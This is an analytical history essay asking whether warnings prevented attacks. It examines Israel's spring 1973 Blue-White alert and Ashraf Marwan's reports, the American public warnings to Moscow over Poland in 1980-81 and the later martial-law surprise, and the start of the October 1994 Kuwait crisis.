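Sadat certainly wanted a war. The former Mossad director quotes him telling his high command in February 1973 that Egyptians would earn far more respect by dying in battle than by accepting the status quo. This private remark from the time is evidence of his general aim, but it doesn't show that he had decided on May.

Abraham Rabinovich, who has written a history of the 1973 war, thinks Sadat did intend to attack in May. In a column reproduced on QOSHE, *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), he writes that Sadat delayed at the request of the Syrian president, Hafez Assad, who needed a few months to absorb tanks and anti-aircraft missiles that the Soviet Union had agreed to supply. On this account, Zeira was right that Egypt would not attack in May, but for the wrong reason.

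The former Mossad director gives two further reasons for delay. Egypt and Syria still lacked some of the air defence, electronic warfare and long-range strike capability they considered necessary. The Soviet Union had also asked Sadat to wait until after the coming summit between Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon, and would supply offensive weapons if the summit produced nothing. These reasons are compatible with Assad's request, and all of them would have applied even if Israel had done nothing.

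In his memoir, *In Search of Identity* (1978), Sadat denied that he had intended to fight in May at all. He wrote that he had used a press campaign and civil defence measures to make Israel believe war was imminent and mobilise. If that is true, the spring crisis was a bluff and the alert was what he wanted. But he was writing after a war in which deceiving Israel had become a matter of national pride, and a leader who had postponed an attack would be tempted to say that he had planned the postponement all along.

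In *The Crossing of the Suez* (1980), Saad el-Shazly, Egypt's chief of staff in 1973, describes a meeting of Egyptian and Syrian commanders in Alexandria in late August that offered the two presidents a choice between attacking in early September and early October. The chapter *We Will be Two Ismails* argues that the two countries had already settled on a joint October offensive by the time of the spring alert. The two accounts could both be roughly right if the leaders agreed in the spring to attack in the autumn and chose the exact day later. Either way, a plan to attack in the autumn leaves less for Blue-White to have prevented in May.

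Israel's new armoured units and better roads are unlikely to have made Sadat abandon a firm plan to attack in May, since he attacked in October despite the risk that Israel was ready. A translated telegram published by Israel State Archives reports Marwan's account of the mood in Cairo just before the October attack. The Egyptians were surprised that Israel seemed not to be reacting to their preparations. Some thought the Israelis did not understand what was happening, but others thought they were confident and ready to destroy the Egyptian army if it attacked. However, the Egyptian and Syrian armies were stronger by October than they had been in May.

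The warning might also have helped to postpone the war less directly. Israel passed its information to Washington, and Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, later took credit for getting the Soviets to make Sadat wait until after the summit. If the Israeli reports prompted Kissinger to press Moscow, and Moscow's pressure moved Sadat, the warning would have been at least partly self-negating even if Blue-White had no effect. *We Will be Two Ismails* rejects Kissinger's claim, arguing that the October timing was already set. Brezhnev also had reasons to oppose a new war just before a summit, so he may have needed no prompting.

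The Blue-White alert probably did not deter Sadat, though his intentions are less certain. He probably considered attacking in May and put it off because of Syria, the Soviet Union and the state of his own army. If so, the spring warning was strictly a false alarm, even though Marwan had correctly reported that Sadat was preparing for war. Gelber is more sceptical, concluding that no attack was imminent and that Israel did little that could have stopped one. Gelber and Rabinovich disagree about Sadat's plans, but neither's account supports the claim that Blue-White deterred him.

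### Marwan's part in it

Another explanation is that Marwan planted the warning on Egypt's behalf. Zeira defended himself after the war by blaming a double agent. In 2025 an investigation by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, summarised in Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*, also concluded that Marwan was a double agent. It found that from late August he attended meetings at which Sadat and Assad planned the attack and set its date, yet gave his Israeli handlers false dates and told them that war would not break out. The Mossad called the findings baseless.

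Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, is the best-known defender of Marwan's loyalty to Israel. In *A Question of Loyalty*, he examines the arguments that Marwan was a double agent and finds them groundless. Coffey thinks Bar-Joseph's strongest argument is that Marwan gave Israel too much important information for a double agent. A service running a double agent hands over true information of little importance, whereas Marwan supplied Egypt's order of battle and, a year ahead, an accurate account of how its army would prepare for war.

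The investigation's findings that Ynet reports begin in August, so they offer little evidence about April. They would matter more if Egypt had controlled Marwan throughout, because a false date in the spring would have been an easy way to make Israel distrust the real one. But an honest spy reporting a plan that his president later postponed would have sent the same message and damaged his own credibility just as much.

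### What Israel's leaders concluded

Without access to Egyptian memoirs, Israeli leaders in the summer of 1973 knew only that Marwan had given a precise date, that Zeira had doubted it, and that the date had passed. Rabinovich writes that insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and that neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge him afterwards. According to Coffey, Dayan stopped giving much weight to Marwan's reports.

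This gave the quiet more weight than it deserved, because one month without war is weak evidence about who understands Sadat, and weaker still if the alert may have prevented an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a minister thinks a sceptic and an alarmist are equally likely to be the better judge of Egypt. The sceptic gives a 10 per cent chance of war in May and the alarmist 50 per cent. If no war comes, the minister should think it only about 64 per cent likely that the sceptic is the better judge, because the alarmist also thought quiet quite possible. If the minister believes the alert had a 50 per cent chance of deterring any planned attack, the figure falls to about 56 per cent.

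Others saw the same events in May as part of a worsening situation. According to an American intelligence estimate of 17 May, which Coffey quotes, Sadat's threats were consistent with both preparing for war and trying to stimulate diplomacy, but he might create such an atmosphere of crisis that failing to act would seem more dangerous to his hold on power than attacking. Roger Merrick, a fairly junior analyst at the State Department, wrote that month that without a credible American peace initiative the chance of war within six months was better than even. The Israeli government also took this view when it told the army to be ready by the end of the summer.

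### The October warnings

The warnings resumed in September, when Rabinovich counts eleven from foreign intelligence sources. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel to speak to Meir. Brookings' *Enigma* notes that what he told her remains controversial, though in some accounts he warned explicitly of a joint attack. The former Mossad director counts 23 unequivocal warnings from the service's top sources between mid-July and the outbreak of war. Unlike in the spring, there were also reports of preparations at the front on an unprecedented scale.

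Egypt had prepared an innocent explanation for its build-up. Its army had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, and it announced another for the first week of October. On 4 October it publicly announced that it was releasing 20,000 reservists. Shazly later wrote that Egypt had called up and released reservists more than twenty times that year. Israeli analysts who had seen troops come and go many times had less reason to think that this build-up was different.

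On 5 October Zeira told the general staff that the odds of a coordinated attack were "lower than low", according to transcripts quoted in The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned*. Elazar was more cautious. The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'* reports his view that there was not sufficient proof that the Arabs did not intend to attack. That reversed the burden of proof, but he did not insist on the response it implied. Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, credits him with a clear approach to managing the risk, since he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front. But he did not get the reserves, who made up 80 per cent of the army's ground forces, according to The Daily Beast's *The Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel in the Yom Kippur War*.

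That night the Mossad's head, Zvi Zamir, met Marwan in London and heard that the attack would come the next day. The Jerusalem Post's *Revealing the source* describes Zamir's dilemma. An unqualified report would almost certainly lead to general mobilisation, which might itself trigger a war. Zamir could have softened the message by adding that Marwan had given similar warnings in December and in the spring and that both had proved false. He judged the signs too strong this time and passed the report on. He also reported that publishing the attack plan might avert the war.

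At 8:05 the next morning, Meir's advisers were still arguing about how many reservists to call. The mobilisation began about four hours before the fighting. Coffey writes that this was enough to stop Syria from overrunning the Golan Heights. In the Sinai, Zeira had told the local commander that he still did not believe in a limited Egyptian war, and the commander did not take his orders seriously.

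### How far the spring alarm was to blame

The best-known evidence that Blue-White contributed to the surprise is a remark that Sadat attributes to Dayan in his memoir. Asked after the war why he had not mobilised in October, Dayan is said to have answered that Sadat had made him do it twice, at ten million dollars a time, so the third time he thought Sadat was not serious. The explanation suited both men, since it made Sadat's deception look brilliant and gave Dayan an excuse. The count of two mobilisations is also doubtful, because Sadat places the second in August, the month in which Israel ended Blue-White.

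Better evidence comes from Zamir's hesitation on the last night, which shows that an experienced officer had the earlier false dates in mind, and from Dayan's loss of faith in Marwan. In an interview with The Jewish Press (2014), Rabinovich said that Marwan's previous warnings had led some people to believe him less. But Zamir overcame his doubts, and the spring episode cannot explain Zeira's error. In December 1972, months before the alert, Zeira had called a canal crossing almost impossible, on much the same reasoning he used in October.

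The alert made other people defer more to Zeira, though they had several other reasons to do so. The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment* reports that Dayan and Elazar accepted his assessment despite their unease because they trusted the "special means", secret taps on Arab communication lines that they expected to reveal an attack in good time. The victory of 1967 had also left the army overconfident, the explanation Gawrych stresses in a study of the war. Marwan had reported that Sadat now planned a limited war that did not require the aircraft and missiles listed as prerequisites in the Concept, but military intelligence refused to believe it. Bar-Joseph regards Zeira's own conduct as a major cause of the failure.

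So many causes discouraged mobilisation that nobody can say Israel would have mobilised on 4 or 5 October if the spring had gone differently. Blue-White probably made mobilisation less likely by raising Zeira's standing and lowering Marwan's. This is true whether or not the alert deterred an attack in May, because Israeli leaders would have seen the same quiet and could have praised Zeira just as warmly. If Egypt had only postponed its attack, the sensible response was to expect another date, as the government already had in its directive to be ready by the end of summer.

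## Western warnings and Soviet restraint in Poland, 1980–81

Late in 1980 the Soviet Union readied troops around Poland, the United States publicly warned it not to intervene, and no invasion followed. After the Cold War, historians obtained minutes from those weeks of the Politburo, the small committee that governed the Soviet Union, along with East German, Czechoslovak, Hungarian and Polish papers. Researchers therefore have much of the Soviet side's own records for Poland, whereas they have had to reconstruct what Iraq and Egypt intended largely from memoirs, interviews and foreign reports.

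The crisis began on 1 July 1980, when Poland's communist government raised food prices and workers across the country went on strike. By the end of August, strikers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdansk had forced the government to accept independent trade unions. Solidarity, the union federation that grew out of the strikes, was soon able to stop factories and railways nationwide. Soviet leaders feared for communist rule in Poland and for the railways that linked the Soviet Union to its army in East Germany. They had sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when communist rule there seemed to be weakening, and into Afghanistan in December 1979. In October 1980 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that "we cannot afford to lose Poland".

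### What American intelligence could see

MacEachin's *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis* (2000) reconstructs the American warnings from declassified reports and from his own part in the CIA's work on Poland. The analysts believed that Polish leaders would not or could not turn their army on the workers, an idea they summed up as "Poles won't shoot Poles". They also thought Polish units might fight Soviet troops who came in uninvited, so they expected Moscow to want about thirty divisions for an invasion. Filling those divisions would require calling up so many reservists and civilian lorries that the CIA at first expected to give two to three weeks' notice.

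In November the analysts saw far less than that. Cloud hid much of the western Soviet Union, and at one point they had evidence about only 12 of the 39 divisions based there and had seen activity in six. By the end of the month they had identified three normally under-strength divisions that were taking in reservists, but little was happening at the supply and support bases, where the strongest sign had appeared before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. On 29 November the Soviet commander in East Germany closed almost the whole border area with Poland to Western military observers until 9 December.

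In an alert memorandum of 2 December, the analysts called the activity around Poland "highly unusual" for the time of year. They reported preparations for an unscheduled joint exercise by Soviet, East German, Polish and possibly Czechoslovak forces. They thought intervention increasingly likely but not necessarily imminent, and admitted they did not know the state of most of the ground forces that would carry it out. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, told President Jimmy Carter in a covering note that he believed the Soviets were readying their forces but did not know whether they had decided to use them.

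### The warnings of December 1980

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wanted a public statement to deter the Soviets and to leave a clear record that the United States had tried. On 3 December Carter sent a private message to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, over the Washington–Moscow hotline. He promised not to exploit events in Poland or threaten legitimate Soviet security interests, and warned that the use of force would badly damage relations. The American embassy confirmed delivery shortly before 4.30 p.m. Washington time, about half past midnight in Moscow. The White House immediately published a statement about an "unprecedented buildup of Soviet forces along the Polish border". That afternoon Brzezinski told reporters that intervention was neither imminent nor inevitable, because he thought a sense of inevitability would make it more likely.

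The most alarming report came from Colonel Ryszard Kuklinski, an officer on the Polish General Staff who was secretly working for the CIA. Since October he had belonged to a small group drafting plans for martial law. In a message of 4 December he reported that a Polish general, acting on orders from the defence ministry of General Wojciech Jaruzelski, had endorsed a plan to admit foreign troops under the pretext of manoeuvres. Fifteen Soviet divisions, two Czechoslovak and one East German would take part. They would regroup at the main Polish army bases, ostensibly for exercises with live ammunition, and then seal off the large cities. Four Polish divisions would join later. He added that the few people who had seen the plans were all crestfallen, but that none was contemplating active resistance.

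People often misreport what Kuklinski wrote about the date. MacEachin quotes the cable in a translation by the historian Mark Kramer, in which Kuklinski gave 8 December as the date for "a state of readiness to cross the Polish border". Such readiness does not imply that anyone had ordered an invasion. When Turner telephoned Brzezinski the next morning, however, Brzezinski noted that eighteen divisions "will enter Poland Monday morning". The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crisis describes Kuklinski's report as news that the Soviets "had decided to invade".

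On 6 December Turner told senior officials that the Soviets would enter Poland on the following Monday or Tuesday. Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the deputy secretary of state held off on a second public warning until they could be "fairly certain", partly because they doubted that Polish leaders would collude with Moscow to the extent Kuklinski described. MacEachin points out that, if the report was right, they would by then have to reverse a decision the Soviets had already made rather than influence one.

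Two errors helped remove their doubts the following morning. During a meeting with Carter, Turner took a phone call and then reported that Moscow and Warsaw had made a "joint decision" to intervene. The written report that followed contained no such statement. Then an Associated Press dispatch began to come in, announcing that the Soviet news agency had confirmed some joint Soviet–Polish military activity, and broke off in mid-sentence. A computer at the wire service had resent an announcement from 9 November, but those present took the dispatch as confirmation of the CIA's analysis.

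At two o'clock on the afternoon of 7 December, the White House said that preparations for a possible Soviet intervention "appear to have been completed". Officials briefed the press on the intelligence behind the statement, as the United States did again before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Carter was more careful in private, writing to allied leaders that "we cannot be confident that this is the case" but that the probability was high enough to justify doing whatever they could to affect Soviet decisions.

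When the clouds cleared in mid-December, satellite photographs showed only three fully mobilised ground divisions in the western Soviet Union, the same three analysts had seen in November. An airborne division that had been preparing to move had stood down. The Soviets could have mobilised a much larger force and sent it home before the sky cleared, but the CIA thought this very unlikely. A government that had taken on the burden of so large a call-up would hardly have reversed it within days, and the three divisions seen earlier still had their reservists.

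### What the troops were for

The opened records largely support Kuklinski's account of the plan. Two documents from East German files and one from Czechoslovak files list the forces due to take part, and all three match his figures for the smaller allies: one East German division, two Czechoslovak and four Polish. They differ on the Soviet share. One East German document lists fifteen Soviet divisions, as Kuklinski did. The other two documents describe the operation as an exercise and list four divisions from the western Soviet Union, and the Czechoslovak one adds a fifth from the Soviet troops already stationed in Czechoslovakia.

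MacEachin suggests that the smaller figure was for the exercise and the larger one for a crackdown that might follow it. An earlier Soviet document supports him. On 25 August the Politburo set up a commission on Poland under Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist. Its members included the defence minister, Dmitrii Ustinov, and the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov. Three days later the commission forwarded a defence ministry request to bring four divisions to full readiness, using up to 25,000 reservists and 6,000 civilian vehicles, and to prepare another five to seven divisions in case the situation got worse. Together with the Soviet divisions already in Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, these come close to Kuklinski's fifteen. Nobody has confirmed that the army carried out the August call-up.

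A force of that size made sense only if the Polish authorities cooperated. *The Soviet Non-Invasion of Poland in 1980/81* (Mastny, 1998) cites Soviet estimates, intercepted by American intelligence, that the operation would need at least thirty divisions without Polish cooperation and as many as forty-five against organised resistance. The CIA's own figure of thirty was therefore reasonable for the invasion its analysts had in mind, but the Soviets were planning to enter by agreement, to frighten Solidarity and, if necessary, to back up Polish forces while they suppressed it.

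Mastny and MacEachin differ over how far Moscow meant to go. Mastny calls the operation an invasion, says American officials were right to expect it on 8 December, and sees the outcome as a conditional postponement. He notes that the East Germans planned field hospitals and that the Czechoslovak army carried large stocks of ammunition and fuel and expected bloodshed. MacEachin thinks Moscow was more likely preparing an exercise on Polish soil to push Polish leaders into imposing martial law themselves, though he allows that the troops might have stayed to help with a crackdown.

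MacEachin's reading fits the state of the forces better. The Soviet General Staff had months to mobilise the remaining divisions in its plan but did not. Brezhnev was due to start a state visit to India on 8 December, and he is unlikely to have chosen to face the press in Delhi on the day his army began crushing a workers' movement. The field hospitals are inconclusive, because a commander taking troops into a hostile country for manoeuvres would also want to be ready to treat casualties.

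The Soviet military preparations were not simply a bluff. MacEachin argues that a government that was only bluffing would have moved more divisions out of their barracks and into plain view, and would not have paid to fill a few with reservists. The Soviets also set up command posts and supply links that the Poles could not detect. The United States had not issued this kind of public warning before the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, so Moscow could not have counted on Washington to detect these preparations by satellite and pass on the threat, as some people have suggested it did.

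The most direct evidence on whether anyone had given an order comes from the Czechoslovak chief of staff, who attended the planning meeting in Moscow on 1 December. He reported two days later that, according to the Soviet chairman, the exercise was "merely prepared" and the political leadership would decide whether and when to carry it out. Foreign troops were therefore preparing to enter Poland, but the decision to send them was still open on the day of Carter's first warning.

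### Who or what changed Moscow's mind

Brezhnev and the other leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, met in Moscow on 5 December. Comparing the dates and times MacEachin gives for each side's actions shows which American steps could have influenced the leaders.

| Date in 1980 | Moscow and its allies | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November | East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, writes to Brezhnev proposing a summit on Poland | The State Department calls the dispute an internal matter for the Poles |
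| 1 December | Soviet officers give allied staffs the plans for the exercise | Carter asks British, West German and French leaders to help prevent intervention |
| 3–4 December | Carter's message reaches Moscow after midnight | The White House publishes its first statement |
| 5 December | The summit ends at 3.30 p.m., which is 7.30 a.m. in Washington | Turner passes on Kuklinski's report at about 9.10 a.m. |
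| 7–8 December | The Soviet military begins a staff and communications exercise on the 8th | The White House publishes its second statement on the 7th |

The second statement cannot have stopped the operation, because Moscow had almost certainly called it off by the end of the summit. Kuklinski's report reached Brzezinski after the leaders had finished talking, so it cannot have stopped the operation either. Only the private message and the public statement of 3 December came in time, by about a day and a half.

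The timing of the summit is also not a sign of American influence, because Honecker's letter shows that the leaders were already discussing a summit a week before Carter wrote. In December 1980 the CIA believed that the Soviets had probably decided to call it only on 4 December, within a day of Brezhnev reading Carter's message. The army had set its readiness date for just after the meeting, which suggests that the Soviets had always meant to decide there.

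According to detailed notes by East German and Hungarian officials, the other leaders at the summit pressed Stanislaw Kania, the head of the Polish party, to use his own forces against Solidarity. Kania answered that he was preparing to do so. He described plans to arrest the most active opponents and to create special groups of trusted party members, who could be armed if necessary. He said the party had already picked 19,000 of these members. Neither set of notes mentions manoeuvres on Polish territory. Brezhnev called for decisive action in his closing speech but did not mention armed intervention.

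Kania later said that in a private conversation with Brezhnev straight afterwards, he had warned that an intervention would set off a national uprising, and that Poles would treat even angels as "bloodthirsty vampires" if they came in that way. He recalled Brezhnev replying, "OK, we will not go in," unless there were complications, and adding that they would not go in "without you". The Soviet interpreter gave much the same account, except that in his version Brezhnev agreed that there would be "no maneuvers".

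Mastny gives Kania's performance more weight than anything the West did. Kania had an obvious reason to remember himself as the man who saved Poland, but the interpreter agreed with his account of the conversation, which makes it credible. The conversation seems less decisive, though, because Brezhnev had already left intervention out of his speech. A hard-line member of the Polish leadership had flown to Moscow the night before, probably to prepare for the meeting, and Soviet bloc leaders normally settled the outcome of such meetings in advance. Kania's private plea may only have confirmed a decision Brezhnev had already made.

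Jaruzelski also claimed some of the credit, writing in his memoirs that he had refused a request from Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Warsaw Pact's commander, to let the troops in on 8 December. Mastny doubts this because no more credible witness supports it, and he assumes only that Jaruzelski begged for a delay.

Soviet explanations from the time support the same conclusion. On 11 December Suslov reported to the Politburo that the Polish comrades understood the danger and that Kania believed they could normalise the situation "by their own means". The passages the State Department quotes do not mention Carter. Brezhnev reportedly told Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, on 8 December that he had planned manoeuvres and postponed them because Polish leaders objected. This is weaker evidence than Suslov's report to his colleagues, because Brezhnev would have been unlikely to tell a foreign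 leader that he had given way to Washington.

### The case for the American warnings

The best evidence that the warnings worked comes from the American side. On 19 December Brzezinski told Carter that a clandestine Soviet source, who had also supplied the invasion plans, now reported that Moscow had postponed the invasion for the "indefinite future". The source said this was mainly because the Western publicity campaign had convinced the Kremlin that the West would retaliate "massively" with political and economic sanctions.

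Brzezinski's report is the kind of evidence that could show a warning was self-negating, since it gives a reason for the Politburo's decision and dates from within two weeks of the event. But it is a summary written in Washington of what somebody said about the Kremlin's motives. Brzezinski had designed the campaign and was reporting its success to the president who had approved it. The report does not show how the source knew why the Politburo had acted, and the source's account does not match what Suslov told the Politburo on 11 December.

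Mastny thinks Brzezinski read the evidence correctly and did all the right things to deter an invasion, yet finds that the American warnings had "no noticeable effect" on Soviet leaders. He argues that they had all but written off Carter, who had lost the November election, and that they could have invaded before Ronald Reagan took office. The point about Carter's authority is fair, and Brzezinski seems to have seen the difficulty. His draft of the 3 December statement was to be issued jointly with Reagan, but Carter removed the reference to consulting him. The opportunity to invade before Reagan took office does not rule out fear of sanctions as one reason the Soviets did not invade.

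Neither MacEachin nor Mastny cites a Soviet document from December 1980 that gives the American warnings as a reason for holding back. The closest evidence is from 10 December 1981, when the Politburo discussed whether to send troops if martial law failed. Andropov opposed sending them, reminding his colleagues that the West had "a variety of economic and political sanctions" ready that would make things very difficult for the Soviet Union. Suslov added that world public opinion would not allow an invasion.

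These minutes show that the prospect of Western retaliation mattered to men who had also taken part in the decisions of 1980, but not that they learned of the danger from Carter's message. Western governments had already imposed penalties over Afghanistan, and Mastny concludes that Soviet leaders worried about sanctions in the long run while paying little attention to particular Western policies. The warnings of 1980 may still have reinforced that worry. MacEachin argues that by late 1981 the Soviets had every reason to expect the United States to tell the world about any invasion force well before it could attack. They would then have faced a forewarned country, unlike in Czechoslovakia.

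A second scare in the spring of 1981 offers a rough comparison. Warsaw Pact forces began a large exercise in and around Poland in March, and the Soviets extended it at the request of Kania and Jaruzelski. That month, police or men acting under their protection beat up Solidarity activists in the town of Bydgoszcz. American officials again publicised the threat and expected troops to enter on the weekend of 28–29 March. Solidarity then brought the country to a standstill with a four-hour strike, and the Polish leaders lost their nerve. On the night of 3–4 April they met Andropov and Ustinov secretly in a railway carriage near the Soviet border. Andropov told the Politburo afterwards that the Poles had "flatly" ruled out both foreign troops and martial law. Here too, the explanation in the Soviet minutes is what the Poles would and would not do. MacEachin, who thinks Moscow probably expected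 to carry out its plan that spring, also attributes its failure to Polish opposition.

The American alarm may even have been useful to Moscow. In April 1981 the Suslov commission advised the leadership to "maximally exploit" the fear that the Soviet Union might send troops, because that fear was keeping Solidarity from trying to take power. Washington's briefings about Soviet divisions made the threat more frightening to the Poles. MacEachin finds that the December summit and the public alarms in the West had a sobering effect on Solidarity's national leaders. On the day of the summit they announced that there were no strikes in Poland and that they planned none. If the absence of strikes made intervention seem less urgent, the warnings may have helped a little to prevent it by restraining Solidarity.

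Carter's warnings are therefore unlikely to have prevented an invasion. The Soviets had prepared to send in troops with the Polish leaders' consent, but those leaders asked them not to. Moscow had good reason to agree, because it wanted the Poles to suppress Solidarity themselves. The warning of 3 December came early enough that it could have had some influence, and it had little downside. Even MacEachin, who doubts that an invasion was coming, considers it "hard to find fault" with what Carter did.

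### Martial law without a warning

The crackdown came a year later, and the United States issued no public warning beforehand. On the night of 12–13 December 1981, Polish soldiers and police deployed across the country, cut communications and arrested Solidarity's leaders. At six in the morning Jaruzelski, who had become prime minister in February and replaced Kania as party leader in October, announced martial law.

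Jaruzelski later defended martial law as a lesser evil that had saved Poland from a Soviet invasion. If he was right, Moscow held back in 1981 only because he imposed it. But the minutes of the Politburo meeting on 10 December contradict him. Andropov said that "we cannot risk it" and that if Solidarity came to rule Poland, "so be it", and his colleagues agreed not to send troops. American intelligence saw no preparations for even a small Soviet support force in the weeks before martial law.

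Considerable evidence also suggests that Jaruzelski feared the Soviets would stay out. Marshal Kulikov's adjutant, Viktor Anoshkin, kept a notebook that historians saw in 1997. In its entries for 11 December, Jaruzelski complains that the Soviets are "distancing" themselves from the Poles and says that Poland cannot start "such a risky adventure" without their support. A 25 November paper from the Polish interior ministry mentions help from Warsaw Pact forces as a possibility if violence spread. According to a KGB report, Kulikov assured Jaruzelski on 8 December that he need not worry about assistance, because the General Staff was dealing with the question.

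Jaruzelski has denied that he asked for troops and has tried to rebut each document. The Soviet minutes may also be unreliable, since some readers think that Andropov and Ustinov were speaking for the record when they insisted that nobody had promised help. A Soviet general has recalled orders to be ready to move into Poland on 14 December, though Kulikov denied this. The Politburo might also have changed its mind if Solidarity had won. But nobody has found evidence that an invasion was coming when Jaruzelski acted, and several records suggest that he wanted the option of Soviet help.

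In September 1981 Kuklinski reported to Washington that the regime was close to carrying out its plans for martial law and that most members of the national defence committee favored going ahead. He said the operation would begin at midnight before a day when factories were closed, and that police would arrest about 600 people in Warsaw alone. On 18 September the CIA's daily intelligence bulletin mentioned a detailed plan for curfews and arrests. Kuklinski had to flee Poland on 7 November, and the CIA brought him to the United States. By then the Polish government knew that the Americans had learned of its plans.

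Yet senior officials said the crackdown surprised them. Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, said publicly that Western governments had been "caught off guard". Two days before the crackdown, the National Security Council approved $100 million in grain credits for Poland, and nobody at the meeting raised the threat of martial law.

MacEachin and Mastny both think the focus on a Soviet invasion contributed to the surprise at the crackdown, and the evidence is strong. Analysts began in 1980 believing that Polish leaders would not use force on their own people without a Soviet intervention, and MacEachin describes this as a mind-set through which they interpreted all later information. So they watched Soviet divisions and were reassured when those stayed in barracks in late 1981. The indicators correctly showed that no invasion was coming, but they were useless for detecting a crackdown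 that needed no Soviet troops.

This is harder to excuse because the CIA had already learned better. After the December 1980 scare, its analysts concluded that Moscow might have been planning to support a crackdown by Polish security forces. According to a January 1981 intelligence estimate, the Soviets would probably hope for Polish forces to take the lead. MacEachin admits that he shared the original assumption. He says that in December 1980 he and his colleagues privately doubted that the Soviets would invade, but for the wrong reason. They had looked for a force big enough to defeat the Polish army and had not found one.

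American diplomacy also overlooked the possibility of a crackdown carried out by Poles. Carter's officials had threatened Moscow with penalties for foreign intervention and insisted that Poles should settle their own affairs, which left room for one. In February 1981 a State Department spokesman made this explicit by suggesting that Washington would regard the use of Polish forces to restore order as a "Polish matter". The department soon added that such a use of force would be of very great concern. Nobody knows whether the remark encouraged Jaruzelski, but he was already preparing martial law.

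Other causes were unrelated to invasion. Mastny blames the CIA for guarding Kuklinski's reports so closely that policymakers could hardly use them. MacEachin agrees that access was tightly controlled but argues that the analysts who had it could still have combined the reports with public evidence and sent the result to the few officials cleared to read it. No one did this, and officials instead received daily items, each with its own cautious interpretation, which the analysts assumed had conveyed the whole message. One State Department official recalled that his working group had discussed martial law but imagined it as a gradual escalation.

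Fear of a false alarm also made some CIA analysts hesitate at the very end. On the evening of 12 December, when telephone lines to Poland were dead and reports of arrests were coming in, the analysts argued over whether to tell the White House that martial law had begun. Those who had studied Kuklinski's plans were sure it had. Others thought the arrests might be part of a local operation and did not want to be blamed if they raised the alarm wrongly. The argument ended when a military analyst, who knew that the plan called for an announcement at six in the morning Warsaw time, checked the incoming reports and came back with news of Jaruzelski's broadcast.

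Martial law was certainly on its way in November, but whether a warning then could have stopped it is another counterfactual question. Jaruzelski has said he took Washington's silence for consent. He has an interest in sharing the blame, but he did meet the American ambassador, at the ambassador's request, about two weeks after Kuklinski's escape, and he received no warning. Haig later said he had not wanted to alert Solidarity and risk violent resistance that the United States would not support, although in a memorandum to Reagan on 1 December he had urged prompt action to prevent a return to dictatorship. A public alert would have deprived Jaruzelski of the surprise his plan depended on, and he had already backed away from martial law in April, when he feared mass resistance. He might have done so again, or he might have gone ahead against a country ready to fight back.

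## The American reinforcement of Kuwait, October 1994

In October 1994 Iraq moved two armoured divisions towards Kuwait, the United States rushed troops to the emirate, and the Iraqi divisions turned back. The crisis resembles the one of 1961, but this time aircraft had photographed the tanks, so their existence was not in doubt. The evidence from the Iraqi side is also better. Iraqi defectors talked to the press, and in 2003 American forces captured recordings of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, discussing the episode with his advisers.

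### The sanctions and the report due on 10 October

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations banned all Iraqi exports, including oil, and all imports except food, medicine and essential civilian supplies. The sanctions were still in force more than three years after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out. They badly hurt Baghdad's middle class, whose support Saddam had long relied on. Herr's *Operation Vigilant Warrior* (1996), a thesis for a US Air Force staff school, puts inflation at 2,000 per cent a year. In September 1994, after the Security Council renewed the sanctions, the government halved the monthly food ration, and food prices doubled in a day.

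Under a 1991 Security Council resolution, Iraq could export oil again once it had met the requirements on weapons of mass destruction (Washington Institute, *UN Sanctions and Iraq's Saber-Rattling*, 1994). Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN inspectors, was due to report on Iraq's compliance on 10 October. Observers expected him to say that only long-term monitoring remained and that a trial period could begin.

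On the Council, France and Russia wanted the trial to last six months, after which Iraq could sell its oil. Iraq owed the two countries a total of about $11 billion. The United States and Britain refused to set a length and wanted to see a wider pattern of good behaviour. All four agreed that Iraq must first recognise Kuwait and the border the UN had drawn.

Iraq therefore had growing support on the Council but no date for an end to the sanctions. On 25 September an official in Baghdad said that his government would reconsider its cooperation with the inspectors if the UN did not ease the sanctions. The language soon became harsher, including a threat that "every Iraqi will be turned into a missile". On 6 October, when Iraqi tanks were already moving, Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, demanded that the inspectors set a date for ending the sanctions.

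### Two divisions on the road south

On 4 October a British Tornado on a reconnaissance flight photographed a tank transporter on the road north of Basra. According to *Between Desert Storm and Iraqi Freedom* (Moger 2021), a US Army official history, analysts in Saudi Arabia first thought the transporter was carrying an old T-55 tank north, but others looked at the pictures again and saw a modern T-72 going south. By 6 October analysts had identified the Hammurabi and Al-Nida divisions of the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, heading for the Basra area. Part of the Al-Nida was coming by rail from Mosul, in the far north.

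President Clinton's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Iraq's Compliance* (1994) states that by 8 October a Hammurabi brigade stood about 20 kilometres from the Kuwaiti border with its artillery facing south. Moger places another brigade 15 kilometres from the border on 9 October. The units carried ammunition, food and fuel, and there were signs on 9 October that the army was setting up supply sites nearby. Clinton concluded that this was "no mere exercise". American analysts thought that Iraq would be able to attack by 13 October.

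Estimates of the force differ because people counted different things. Herr reports that troops in southern Iraq rose from about 50,000 to 71,000 and tanks from 650 to 1,090. Clinton's letter gives 64,000 men on 8 October, and *Iraq's Military Capabilities* (Eisenstadt, 1994) gives 80,000 for a few days later. The British government counted only the Republican Guard and estimated 20,000 men and up to 300 tanks, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1995). The reinforcement was therefore probably about 20,000 men, and much of the disagreement is about troops who were already in the south.

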